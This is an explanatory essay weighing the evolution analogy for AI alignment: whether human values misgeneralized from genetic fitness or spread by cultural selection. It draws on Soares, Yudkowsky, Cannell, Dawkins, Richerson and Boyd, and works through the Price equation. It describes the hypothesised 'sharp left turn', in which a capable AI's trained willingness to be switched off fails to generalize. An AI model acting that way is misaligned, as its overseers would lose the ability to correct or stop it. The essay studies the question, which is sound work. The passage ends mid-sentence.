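# Do human values misgeneralize from genetic fitness, or were they selected by culture?

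## The evolution argument about AI and the terms it needs

Writers on AI safety often argue by analogy with human evolution. For millions of years, natural selection favoured ancestors whose behaviour spread their genes. Yet people today care about friendship, music, justice and good food, and many use contraception. These writers argue that if such a long and severe process failed to produce creatures that aim to spread their genes, training an AI system towards a goal may also fail to produce a system that aims at that goal.

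The analogy has drawn many replies. One is that it leaves out culture. People inherit genes from their parents, but they also inherit beliefs, norms and values from one another, and some of these spread better than others. A value that looks like a failure of genetic selection might therefore have spread through cultural selection. Comparing the two views requires some terms from biology, machine learning and the study of culture.

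### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Genes come in variants, which parents pass to their offspring. If carriers of one variant leave more offspring than carriers of another because they are better suited to their surroundings, the first variant makes up a larger share of the next generation. Suppose that half of a population carries variant A and half carries variant B, that each offspring inherits its variant from a single parent, and that carriers of A leave three offspring for every two that carriers of B leave. A's share rises from 50 percent to 60 percent in one generation and to about 69 percent in the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006), biologists have traditionally defined evolution as any change in a population's genetic make-up, although the definition has its critics.

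Some of that change is due to chance alone, which geneticists call drift and which can make a variant common in a small population. A *selector* is a process that makes some variants more common than others by a criterion that one can state before looking at the result. Natural selection is a selector because a biologist can say in advance that variants that raise their carriers' reproduction will tend to spread. Drift is not, because it has no such criterion. If the criterion didn't have to be stated beforehand, anything that became common would count as selected, and calling it selected wouldn't explain why it spread.

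Counting only an animal's own offspring can miss part of how its genes spread, because relatives share genes. An animal that gives food to its sister may raise fewer young itself, but the sister may raise more, and she has a better than average chance of carrying the same gene for sharing. In 1964 William Hamilton worked out when a gene for such help can spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives his condition as *b* > *c*/*r*, or equivalently *rb* > *c*. Here *c* is the helper's cost and *b* is the recipient's benefit, both in expected offspring, and *r* is their relatedness, which is the chance that the two carry copies of one gene from a shared ancestor at a given place in the genome. Relatedness is one half for full siblings, one quarter for grandparent and grandchild, and one eighth for full cousins.

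*Inclusive genetic fitness* is an individual's effect on the reproduction of itself and its relatives, each weighted by genetic relatedness. If a helper gives up one child so that a full sibling can raise three more than otherwise, the effect is ½ × 3 − 1, a gain of half a child, and selection favours the help. If the recipient were a cousin, the effect would be ⅛ × 3 − 1, a loss of five eighths of a child. Each child is counted only once. If the sibling later returns the favour, the extra children count towards the sibling's inclusive fitness, because the sibling's action produced them. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend this way of counting against biologists who would also credit individuals with the help they receive. Both sides measure fitness in offspring but disagree about who gets credit for them.

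Wild and West call it a useful approximation that selection leads organisms to appear *as if* designed to maximize their fitness. The "as if" matters because an animal can behave in ways that raise its inclusive fitness without any idea of fitness or kinship. For example, many birds feed whatever young they find in their nest. This works without the birds having to recognize their relatives, because those young are nearly always their own. A cuckoo exploits this behavior by laying its egg in another bird's nest, so the host feeds the cuckoo's chick.

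### The argument in brief

The evolution argument applies this point to people. Throughout human ancestry, selection kept genes that raised inclusive fitness. It worked through drives such as hunger, sexual desire and affection for children, which guided early ancestors who could not have thought about genes. Humans eventually came to understand reproduction, and later genetics. They could then have eaten, mated and planned in order to spread their genes. Instead, they kept the old drives and invented contraception, which lets people satisfy sexual desire while preventing the reproduction for which selection had favoured it. The lesson for AI is that hard selection for one thing can produce a capable mind that wants another, and that greater understanding does not remove the difference. The best-known version of the argument is in Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022).

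The claim is about what individual people try to do, so it is compatible with there being billions of them. In the online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell takes those billions as proof that evolution succeeded with humanity as a whole. His opponent answers that people plainly and knowingly pass up chances to have more descendants.

### What training shares with selection

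A neural network computes its output from a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the output is from what they want. This score is called the loss. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss. It then adjusts every weight a little in the better direction and repeats the process, often many thousands of times.

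In both gradient descent and natural selection, a criterion determines which changes last, and the reason for a good score makes no difference. An ape that eats because it is hungry and an imaginary ape that eats to spread its genes do equally well if they eat the same meals. Likewise, two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, even if they would behave differently on other inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, treats natural selection and gradient descent as two cases of an outer optimization process that shapes an inner one.

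Natural selection and gradient descent also differ. Natural selection sorts a population of living variants that arose by mutations, which occur regardless of whether they would be useful. Gradient descent usually alters a single network in a calculated direction, and its "variants" are the slightly different weights that the network might have had. The loss function is also not the only criterion, since Cannell's opponent in the dialogue points out that engineers keep or drop some design ideas according to how well the resulting systems perform. Cannell prefers to make the comparison at that higher level. He matches the genome to the short program that specifies a network and its learning rule, and a brain's lifetime learning to training. This choice matters because it makes a person's adult values the product of both evolution and the learning that takes place within it.

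A process can select for good performance without producing a goal that matches its selection criterion. *Misgeneralization* is one form of this mismatch, in which a goal served the criterion in the conditions that formed it but stops serving it in new conditions. A standard example is the taste for sweet and fatty food, which steered people towards scarce calories before foods like ice cream existed. Calling a goal misgeneralized therefore involves three claims that need separate evidence: that a particular selector shaped the goal, that the goal once met that selector's criterion, and that it stopped doing so because conditions changed. If a goal now serves genetic fitness badly, the first claim may still be false, because some other selector may have shaped the goal.

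Soares's prediction about AI adds a claim about timing. The *sharp left turn* is the predicted moment when an AI's abilities extend to new domains but the good behaviour it was trained for does not. He imagines developers who train a system in games and simulations to follow instructions, answer moral questions correctly and let its operators switch it off. This works until the system becomes able to master fields far from its training. Its skills then carry over to those fields, but its willingness to be switched off does not. His model is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, who reached the Moon although no ancestor had survived by being good at rocketry. He does not limit the prediction to systems that redesign themselves.

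In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky argues that abilities generalize better than goals because false beliefs about how things work lead to failed predictions in any domain, which creates steady pressure to correct them and think better. There is no similar pressure to correct a goal that fitted the training examples but diverges from the developers' intention elsewhere, since a system can pursue that goal with perfectly accurate beliefs.

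That answer is theoretical and would need defending whatever had happened in human history. The *sharp-left-turn inference* is the narrower step from "human goals diverged from genetic fitness" to "an AI's goals will diverge from its training target". It depends on a reading of human history, and therefore on what selected human values.

### Culture as a second inheritance

Researchers who study cultural evolution define *culture* broadly. A typical definition, from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, covers any information that affects people's behaviour and that they acquire from others by teaching, imitation or other social learning. A *cultural trait* is a belief, norm, value or practice that someone acquires this way. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, describes how people pass on such traits as an inheritance process that runs parallel to the genetic one.

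Evolution by selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how well the variants spread. It doesn't require DNA. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder uses the example of arrows to show how culture can meet these conditions. Hunters in a community use arrows of different lengths. Young hunters learn from older ones, so the lengths persist. Some lengths bring down more game, and these become more common.

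Traits learned from others can become more common in two ways. A hunter with good arrows eats better and may raise more children, who learn his arrow length from him. This is ordinary natural selection acting on a trait passed on by teaching. But other people's children may also notice his success and copy his arrows, which spreads the length even if he has no children. This second process is *cultural selection*, in which a trait becomes more or less common because its holders are more or less influential than others. *Cultural fitness* measures how much a person's version of a trait influences the versions held by those who learn from them. A childless master hunter with thirty pupils has high cultural fitness but little genetic fitness, unless his teaching helps feed his relatives. As Nettle (2020) says in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, two inheritance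 systems entail two distinct fitnesses.

How far the two fitnesses diverge depends partly on who learns from whom. Human genes pass from parent to child. Cultural traits can pass the same way, which is called *vertical transmission*, but they can also spread by *horizontal transmission*. Strictly, this means transmission between members of one generation, though the term is also used loosely for transmission between any peers or unrelated people. Learning from unrelated adults of the parents' generation is called *oblique transmission*. A trait that prevents its holders from having children can be passed on only if people also learn from others besides their parents, such as teachers, friends and strangers. According to *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, researchers have demonstrated that transmission outside the parent–child line can maintain traits that are bad for their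 holders, though such traits can turn out to be useful in a changing environment. Horizontal transmission can also spread a technique through a population within a lifetime, while a useful gene needs many generations, and mass media let one person reach millions.

A *transmission bias* is a regular tendency of learners to alter a trait as they learn it, or to prefer some traits or some people to copy. One such bias is conformity, which in this field means adopting the majority's trait more often than random copying would produce. In Vallinder's example, a shopper checks five websites and finds that three recommend the same headphones. A shopper who copied a site at random would buy that pair 60 percent of the time, and a conformist would buy it more often than that. Modelling shows that conformity is advantageous in many environments, because the common trait is often the locally useful one,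 and that it can preserve differences between groups. Its real importance is disputed. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* cites modelling in which people's other biases tend to override it.

People also copy the successful, as the young hunters do. When success is hard to judge, they copy the prestigious, the people whom others watch and defer to. This saves effort, but it misfires when a celebrity's endorsement sells products the celebrity knows nothing about. Mesoudi adds that a preference for prestigious models can reinforce itself and drive ever more elaborate displays, such as enormous mansions, much as mate choice drove the evolution of the peacock's tail. Whether people copy a trait also depends on its content. People attend readily to news about kin, reputation, norms and dangerous animals, and Vallinder attributes this to natural selection, which favoured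 attention to information that helped people survive and reproduce.

Cultural inheritance is looser than genetic inheritance. A learner who averages the lengths of three successful hunters' arrows, say 70, 74 and 81 centimetres, inherits a length of 75 centimetres without copying any one of them. Learners also change what they receive. Nettle gives the example of songs that become simpler over the generations because singers forget the difficult passages, while no singer attracts more pupils than another. The songs come to look well designed for human memory without any cultural selection. The sceptics Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin go further, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reports, and deny that culture has any counterpart to natural selection. Nettle's example does not support a conclusion that broad, but it does mean that the spread of a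 value is not enough to show that cultural selection spread it.

Vallinder's other example is a norm of sharing food, which affects a whole community. A community that shares generously may hold together better and lose fewer members in bad seasons, and the norm spreads as the community grows. In *cultural group selection*, norms spread because the groups that hold them survive, grow, win or are imitated more than other groups. Biologists usually reject group-level explanations of cooperation, but some researchers think human culture is an exception because conformity and norm-following keep groups different from one another.

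### Which selector?

If both genetic and cultural selection shaped humans, it is unclear which one human values should be compared with. For example, a couple might stay childless for the sake of careers that they learned to admire from teachers and friends.

One answer is that their values misgeneralized from genetic selection. Drives for status and comfort once led to surviving children, but in a world with salaries and contraception they no longer do. Another answer is that culture selected those values. Either people who put their work first become the teachers, managers and writers whom others copy, or societies that honour such work prosper and are imitated. By either criterion, the couple's ambition is a success. The last answer is that genes still limit culture. Genetic selection built the minds that do the learning, including their sense of what is worth copying, and it still acts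 through who has children. Culture can therefore move values away from genetic fitness only so far, or only for so long.

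## The case that human values misgeneralized from genetic fitness

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, each argued in a 2022 essay that human values misgeneralized from genetic selection. They made the case together in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". A critic of the book writes in *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* that this evolutionary argument is their main support for the claim that no method based on gradient descent will reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.

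### From hunger to condoms

Soares argues that the hunger and sexual desire of our ape ancestors kept driving human behavior even after humans could reason about fitness. Soares writes that people "invent condoms" and would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with calculations of fitness.

He also argues that stupidity is not the explanation, since clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to stop liking good meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires. Applying the lesson to AI on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that slight deviations from what developers want, harmless while a system is weak, can become very large once it is more capable.

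Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human behaviour separated from genetic fitness late in a rapid takeoff in human ability, which he dates to roughly the last 50,000 years. In his view, farming, which arrived about 40,000 years into that period, did not immediately cause the separation. The separation came with a burst of technology, including contraception, that was far too fast for natural selection to keep up. People also reflected on themselves more and "started being programmed a lot more by cultural evolution". Many drives had served fitness only because ancestral conditions held, so they stopped serving it when those conditions changed together. Yudkowsky does not measure how well behaviour served fitness before or after farming, so the timing is a broad historical judgement.

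Yudkowsky next points out that humans did not end up with inclusive fitness as a goal, even though evolution selected for that simple and exact criterion. He calls human evolution the only known case of an outer selection process producing general intelligence. One case is weak support for a general rule, so he and Soares also try to explain why selection did not instill that goal.

### Why selection produced drives

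Their explanation depends on which solutions arise first. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a squirrel that hides nuts. A squirrel could in principle store food as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in the spring. But it would need a brain that understood winter, eating, mating and the links between them, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any such brain existed. A slight urge to hide nuts improved a squirrel's chances straight away. Over generations that urge became a compulsion, and no squirrel had to know what it was for. The few studies of the question suggest that squirrels fail to recover upwards of 70 percent of the nuts they hide. A squirrel that planned might do better, but selection can favour only the variants that arise.

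Human taste has a similar history. Genes that linked the taste of sugar to an existing reward system were enough to make people seek calories. Linking reward to nutrition itself would have required genes that built a concept of health, supplied knowledge of which foods were healthy and tied that knowledge to appetite. Sweetness therefore became a proxy for nutrition, because it was easy to detect and usually accompanied nutritious food. People have since invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* notes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, even against their cravings. Still, dieters usually want to be healthy or attractive, and few diet in order to have more descendants.

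Better reasoning did not replace these proxies with a desire for genetic fitness. Soares's explanation matches Yudkowsky's view that experience corrects beliefs but not goals. Yudkowsky calls the goal a "free parameter". A hunter who reasons better about tracks will also reason better about weather, but neither skill gives him a reason to care about his genes instead of meat.

Two other pages of the supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent* and *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, extend the case beyond appetites to morality. Ancestral humans lived in tribes where they had limited ability to deceive one another and to keep track of who was related to whom, so a general sense of alliance and reciprocity that could apply to anyone was useful. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a small genome that has to specify an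 entire brain has no room for a complete guide to lying. It is simpler for genes to make an animal look like a good friend by making it a real one. On this account, kindness to a stranger on another continent would come from an old drive that still operates where it no longer helps anyone's genes.

This is a plausible reconstruction of ancestral life, but it is harder to check than the story about sugar. It also weakens the parallel with AI, as its authors recognize, because gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and so has less need for the simple solution that made humans kind. They take this as a reason to expect less kindness from AI.

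### Measuring people against what they could do

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell's opponent proposes comparing the inclusive fitness modern humans have with how much they could have if they were anything like fitness maximizers. This comparison is a reply to the observation that many people want children and love them dearly, which might suggest that human goals stayed close to fitness.

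Suppose a man raises two children and could also have fathered eighteen more through sperm banks without harming the two. He has had a tenth of the children he could have had, a shortfall that the number two alone would not reveal. A stag that loses every fight may leave no young, but it has no shortfall if trying harder would not have produced any. Comparing offspring with the number an individual could have had therefore answers an objection from Cannell, that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce and nobody thinks this shows that something went wrong.

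People fall far short of this standard. Men rarely show much interest in donating sperm, and many couples who could raise children avoid conceiving. In *A lot of people want kids*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas people who wanted gene copies would pay the banks. People compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than to donate. Most tyrants could have had thousands of children but did not try to.

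Other evidence comes from thought experiments. Cannell's opponent is revolted by the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of oneself, which a pure fitness maximizer would welcome. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and prevents every illness without changing the child's personality. They expect most parents would eventually welcome it, because humans are "people who like having children, having families, having fun" and do not care about DNA as such. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks readers whether they would agree to die and be replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible, which would be close to ideal for a fitness maximizer.

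Yudkowsky described how such maximizers would behave in an earlier essay on Read the Sequences. They would have sex only to reproduce and would refuse candy once it harmed their chances. Women past childbearing would look after grandchildren until they became a net drain on the family, and would then kill themselves.

A few people do come close to pursuing genetic fitness. Cannell mentions men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, some of whom have committed crimes that carry long prison sentences. His opponent accepts most of these cases, along with women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but thinks they are very rare. Cannell also mentions Elon Musk, who has many children, but the opponent answers that Musk could have far more if he seriously tried to donate sperm.

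Cannell's deeper objection is that a brain runs on about 20 watts and could never calculate how every act affects its fitness, so a collection of proxies is the best design available. He adds that it makes no difference to selection whether someone left no children because they died young or because they chose not to have any. The limit on computing power explains well why humans have proxies, but it is a poor explanation of why men who know about sperm banks don't donate, since deciding to donate takes no difficult calculation. And even if selection is indifferent to whether someone chose to be childless, the choice matters to the argument about AI because it shows what the person was trying to do.

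The researcher TurnTrout raised another difficulty in a comment on Soares's essay, arguing that ancestral history fits two ideas equally well. Selection may have favoured copies of genes, or copies of all the information patterns that make up a person, whatever their medium. On the wider reading, parents who accept the DNA-free treatment lose much less, since their children still carry on many of their traits. But this reading shrinks the apparent failure by replacing inclusive genetic fitness with a broader criterion, under which selection might also favour beliefs and norms.

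Soares concedes that evolution cannot want anything. Cannell's opponent came to a similar view during the dialogue, and stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution. The opponent instead used the term *selection-misaligned*, which applies when a process selects strongly for one thing but produces a planner that pursues another. The counterfactual measure is good evidence that people fit this description, but it doesn't show where their goals came from. A man who ignores sperm banks may be following old drives for sex and esteem, which donation does not satisfy, or an idea of fatherhood that he learned from the people around him.

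### How old drives lead to new behaviour

People now do many things that no ancestor did, and some of their causes look new too. A defender of the evolution argument explained how this could happen without any new drive in a comment on Kaj Sotala's post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, which disputes whether evolution optimized humans for fitness at all.

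Drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. The drive to breathe is barely distinct from breathing, but altruism, the fear of death and the desires for knowledge and justice specify almost nothing about what to do. Genetic selection strengthened such desires because of what they led to in ancestral conditions, but each person has to work out how to satisfy them. Curiosity, which once led people to find out which plants were edible, now leads them to write abstract mathematics and launch rockets.

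The commenter's main example is the eradication of disease. For nearly all of history, nobody could do anything meaningful towards it. People did not know how diseases worked, and they often put them down to divine punishment or persuaded themselves that disease and death were necessary. Then, in an instant of evolutionary time, people learned to mass-produce microscopic biological products, set up international bodies to coordinate the work, and eradicated smallpox. The commenter thinks that they acted on the curiosity, altruism and fear of death they had always had, and that what changed was how much they knew, although from the outside humans might seem to have acquired a new drive to eradicate disease.

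If this is right, a sudden change in what people pursue is not by itself evidence that culture also selected their values, even though speed is one of the main reasons to suspect culture, since genes cannot change much in a few generations. Sotala agreed in his reply that old drives can produce very new behaviour, but he doubted that a motive people in any era would recognize amounts to a sharp left turn. One weakness of the mechanism is that curiosity and fear of death are just as compatible with enduring smallpox and praying, as people did for centuries. Drives this general can be made to fit almost any value after the fact, so they explain a particular value only together with an account of why people satisfied them in that way.

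### Where culture fits

Soares barely discusses culture in his 2022 essay. He mentions critics who say that humans gained their power over other animals by inventing culture, and that nothing arising within human culture could produce a similar jump in power. He declines to argue with them in the essay. Their objection is about the source of human abilities and doesn't address the source of human values.

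Yudkowsky lists the growing influence of culture, alongside advanced technology, among the changes late in human history that created new conditions in which old drives misfire. For example, the habit of copying prestigious people may no longer serve fitness when those people are childless celebrities. In the account of abstract drives, culture is also something people make to satisfy drives they already have. Contraception is one such product. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that whenever technology has offered humanity more of what it likes, such as sex without reproduction, humanity has accepted it.

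Neither role makes culture a selector in its own right, and Cannell's opponent gives a reason for leaving it out. The opponent separates two processes. One is the tendency of anything that copies itself, whether an organism, a gene or a catchy idea, to become common. The other is genetic selection along the line of descent from the first living thing to humans, which the opponent holds supplied "the vast majority of the optimization power going into designing humans". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evolutionary psychologists similarly usually assume that genetic inheritance is the most important kind in every species, including humans.

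The opponent's claim is easy to believe about the brain, although the opponent does not try to measure how much genes and culture each contributed. The senses, reward systems and ability to learn took many millions of years of genetic selection. But people can learn much of what they value from others even if genes account for nearly all of the brain's design. For example, genetic selection produced the capacity for language, but no gene makes one child speak French and another Japanese. So the opponent's claim could be true even if culture selected many of the particular norms and ambitions that people hold.

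### Predictions, and the problem of variation

If human values misgeneralized from genetic fitness, people should want the things that accompanied fitness in ancestral conditions, and should keep wanting them after the connection breaks, even if they learn about genetics. They should also adopt technologies that satisfy a drive without producing descendants, so values and fitness should move further apart as technology improves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this, and cite falling birth rates as a sign. Basic motives should also be much the same everywhere, because people everywhere share nearly all their genes. The love of sweet food, affection for children and the wish for esteem fit this prediction well.

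The misgeneralization account fits values that differ between societies less well. In his reply to the commenter, Sotala imagines a tribal warrior who prizes valour and thinks it fine to kill or enslave the neighbouring tribe. The warrior would find universal human rights alien and a life spent in an office contemptible. He and the office worker may have no relevant genetic differences, and the drives they share cannot alone explain why they disagree.

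A defender can argue that the values selection produces depend on circumstances. Selection can produce genes whose effects vary with conditions, as when an animal grows long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat. Sotala suggests that people similarly have deep values that stay fairly constant, and learn strategies for satisfying them that come to feel like their own tastes and identities. On this account, a warrior wants love, respect and power, and he came to admire fighting because that was how men got them where he grew up.

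A drive for respect explains quite well why someone raised among warriors admires warriors, but not why his society honours them in the first place. People earn respect by doing what their neighbours already respect, so the same drive would work equally well in a society that honoured monks or merchants. Surroundings may explain some of the differences, since raiding brings in more where there are herds to steal. But two societies with similar genes, land and tools can still honour different things. The members of each society learned its norms from one another, and the drives they all share do not explain why one set of norms lasted in one society and a different set in its neighbour.

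## The case that values are selected for how well they spread

Cultural selection might explain why neighbouring societies honour different things if shared drives do not. A value whose holders have a lot of influence can spread even if it gives them fewer descendants.

### From memes to models

In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined the word *meme* for a unit of culture that people pass on by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. He argued that genes matter to evolution because they are replicators, things that make copies of themselves, and that a replicator need not consist of DNA. Once brains could imitate, ideas could multiply too. He thought biologists who ask what religion or ritual does for genes, individuals or groups therefore overlook the possibility that a cultural trait evolved "simply because it is advantageous to itself".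 Dawkins meant this as shorthand, since ideas have no aims. The ideas we find around us are mostly those with properties that got them copied.

Dawkins's clearest example is celibacy. A gene for celibacy would have almost no chance of spreading, but priests can pass the norm to boys who have not yet decided how to live. Dawkins supposes, for the sake of argument, that marriage would take up time and attention that a priest otherwise gives to his flock. A celibate priest would then influence more boys than a married one, so the behaviour that leaves him childless would also help the norm spread. Dawkins treats celibacy as a minor part of a set of religious ideas that help one another spread. Fear of hell, for instance, keeps people observant, and praise for faith without evidence discourages them from asking questions.

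Some of Dawkins's colleagues objected that this only postpones the question. If the idea of a god spreads because it appeals to people, they argued, the explanation for its appeal leads back to the genes that built their brains. Dawkins agreed that such brains probably had genetic advantages, but he answered that cultural evolution need not serve genetic evolution once it has begun. Values could therefore move away from genetic fitness, but his answer doesn't establish how far, since genes that shape people's tastes could still steer much of what spreads. Dawkins later wrote that he was unsure whether human culture meets the conditions for Darwinian evolution, and that his main purpose had been to show that DNA might not be the only replicator.

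Predicting whether a value will spread requires more detail about who learns from whom. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published mathematical models of this in a 1981 book, and Boyd and Richerson published theirs in a 1985 book. According to *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, the models of these four researchers and their collaborators form the core of the field. In *Does biology constrain culture*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) credits both books with the important result that, under some patterns of learning, people behave in ways that a model without culture would not predict. He did not consider either demonstration conclusive, in part because Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman did not let genes and culture evolve together.

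In *Not by Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd (2004) argue that the properties that make culture useful also produce lasting maladaptation, or behaviour that lowers genetic fitness. For example, a young farmer who copies a prosperous neighbour can't tell which habits brought the prosperity, so he may adopt the neighbour's late marriage along with his crop rotation. If he tested each habit first, he would lose most of the benefit of learning from others. Richerson and Boyd thus agree with Dawkins that values can spread at the expense of genes, but doubt that the analogy between memes and genes helps explain how.

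In the debate about AI, Jacob Cannell used the idea to answer the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution. He argued that the evolution of memes and other information is taking over from biological evolution, because the patterns that are successfully copied are less and less often just genes. His opponent replied that anyone who welcomes this is misaligned with biological evolution. Cannell agreed that he was somewhat misaligned with a criterion that counts only literal DNA, though he noted that he was having children. He considered himself increasingly aligned with broader criteria.

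"Usurping" is a claim about relative strength. Testing it requires some way to measure the two selectors on the same scale.

### The same change, counted two ways

George Price devised an equation that separates selection from other causes of change, and he expected the mathematics of selection to apply outside genetics too. El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, used it to define terms such as fitness and selection for culture, where researchers had no agreed definitions. The genetic version is

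Δz̄ = cov(v, z) + E_v(Δz)

and the cultural version is

Δz̄ = cov(c, z) + E_c(Δz).

Here *z* is a number that describes a person's version of a trait. For a norm that people either hold or don't, holders have *z* = 1 and everyone else has *z* = 0. The bar stands for an average, so *z̄* is the share of people who hold the norm, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that share from one generation to the next.

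The letter *v* stands for a person's relative genetic fitness, their number of children divided by the population average. Someone with a *v* of 1.5 has 50 percent more children than average. The letter *c* stands for relative cultural fitness, a person's influence on the next generation's versions of the trait divided by the average influence. Both *v* and *c* average 1.

The covariance term, cov, measures selection. It is the average of the product of fitness and *z*, minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when people who hold the norm have higher fitness than other people. The last term measures change during transmission. Δ*z* without the bar is the difference between a person's version of the trait and the average version among those who inherit or learn from that person. E_v and E_c average these differences across the population, giving more weight to people with more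 children or more influence.

The cultural equation follows from averaging *z* over the learners. Each person contributes to the next generation in proportion to *c*, and their learners end up with *z* + Δ*z*, so the new average is the average of *c* × (*z* + Δ*z*). Subtracting the old average, *z̄*, leaves two terms. The first is the average of *c* × *z* minus *z̄*, which equals cov(c, z) because *c* averages 1. The second is the average of *c* × Δ*z*, which is E_c(Δz). The genetic equation follows in the same way, with children in place of learners.

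Suppose half of a population holds a norm of long schooling and few children. Holders have one child each and everyone else has three. For simplicity, each child has a single parent. The average is two children, so *v* is 0.5 for holders and 1.5 for the others. The average of *v* × *z* is 0.25, because half the population contributes 0.5 and the other half contributes nothing. Subtracting average *v* times average *z*, which is 1 × 0.5, gives a covariance of −0.25. If children copy their parents, the norm therefore falls from 50 percent to 25 percent in one generation. A head count gives the same result, since 100 holders leave 100 children and 100 other people leave 300.

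Now suppose that people learn from whoever influences them, and that holders more often become teachers, managers and writers. Holders have a *c* of 1.4 and the others 0.6. The covariance is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, and if everyone learns only this way, the share of people who hold the norm rises to 70 percent.

Some people will not keep what they learn. If one in seven of those who would acquire the norm drops it, perhaps after deciding that they want a big family, E_c(Δz) is 0.7 × −1/7 = −0.1, and the norm reaches only 60 percent. If two in seven drop it, the norm stays at 50 percent. If more do, it becomes rarer, even though its holders are still the people others imitate most.

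The genetic equation can describe the same rise from 50 to 60 percent. Selection still contributes −0.25, so the transmission term must be +0.35. That term is positive because many children of non-holders have picked up the norm from someone other than their parent. Both equations are correct, but the spread of the norm appears in the genetic one as children failing to resemble their parents, and in the cultural one as a difference in influence between holders and other people.

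Neither equation predicts anything by itself. Nettle, a co-author of the 2014 article, accepts that Price's equation is a mathematical tautology and finds it useful for sorting changes that have already happened. Price's equation also tracks only the share of people who hold a norm, which can rise from 50 to 60 percent while the population shrinks.

### What each route of learning favours

If children learned values only from their parents, a person's only pupils would be their own children, and *c* would equal *v*. Cultural selection would favour values that lead people to raise many children and values that keep those children loyal, such as respect for parents and distrust of outside teachers. Preaching to strangers would not spread values. The match with genetic fitness would still be imperfect, because parents also teach adopted children and some children abandon what they were taught.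 A couple with three children, one of whom abandons the family's faith, passes it on to two people, the same number as a couple with two children who both keep it.

When people also learn values from peers and unrelated adults, a value's spread depends less on how many children its holders have and more on how many people they reach and persuade. In the schooling example, suppose that each learner takes part of their values from a parent and the rest from the wider society. The norm neither spreads nor declines when parents supply four ninths of the influence, since a holder's overall cultural fitness is then 4/9 × 0.5 + 5/9 × 1.4 = 1. It declines if parents have more influence than that and spreads if they have less.

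*Proselytizing* is the most direct case because the duty to spread the value is part of the value. A faith whose members each raise two children who stay in it doubles in a generation. A faith whose members each raise only one such child but also convert two strangers triples. This advantage cannot last forever, because successful missionaries gradually run out of people to convert. The first faith may catch up later, since births don't require outsiders.

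*Prestige* influences whom learners choose to copy, which can raise or lower genetic fitness. Nettle shows this by applying Price's equation to an imaginary trait, the tendency to do whatever produces the most descendants in the current environment. If people with more of this trait are also more influential, cultural selection raises genetic fitness, as could happen where respected hunters feed larger families. If winning prestige takes time away from having children, as it may in a modern career, cultural selection lowers genetic fitness.

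The misgeneralization account may well be right that an old habit of copying prestigious people is misfiring. But the habit, like the drive for respect, does not determine which values people acquire through it.

Education puts children under the influence of unrelated adults for years. In passages that appear in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, Richerson and Boyd argue that modern economies need educated managers, politicians and other professionals, who earn high wages. Beliefs that lead to prestige and economic success can spread through imitation even if they reduce fertility. Richerson and Boyd attribute the demographic transition, the historical shift to small families, at least partly to increased learning from people other than parents. Schooling also has an advantage in spreading, because almost every teacher stayed in education for a long time, so children see few adults in the classroom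 who left school early and did well.

*The Origin and Evolution of Cultures*, by the same researchers, extends this to professionals with no children, arguing that they can succeed culturally as long as they influence the beliefs and goals of their students, employees or subordinates. Jason Collins quotes the passage in *Maladaptive ideas* and replies that being a professional does not in itself limit how many children someone has. He also contrasts this account with the usual one in economics, where parents weigh the number of children against how much they can invest in each. Such parents could choose small families without imitating anybody, so evidence that educated people have fewer children does not by itself favour cultural selection.

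### How a learned value becomes an end

People who imitate the ambitions of those around them may care about those ambitions only as a way to get something else. For example, a student might want a degree purely for the respect it brings. Culture would then have taught her a strategy, but her underlying value would still be an old drive for respect.

Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, separate the two possibilities with terms from computer science. A person's *transition function* contains their beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes, and their *reward function* contains how much they want each outcome for its own sake. Learning that a degree brings respect changes the transition function, while coming to love scholarship changes the reward function. Rigoli and Lennon argue that culture does change the reward function, and they describe two kinds of learning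 that do this.

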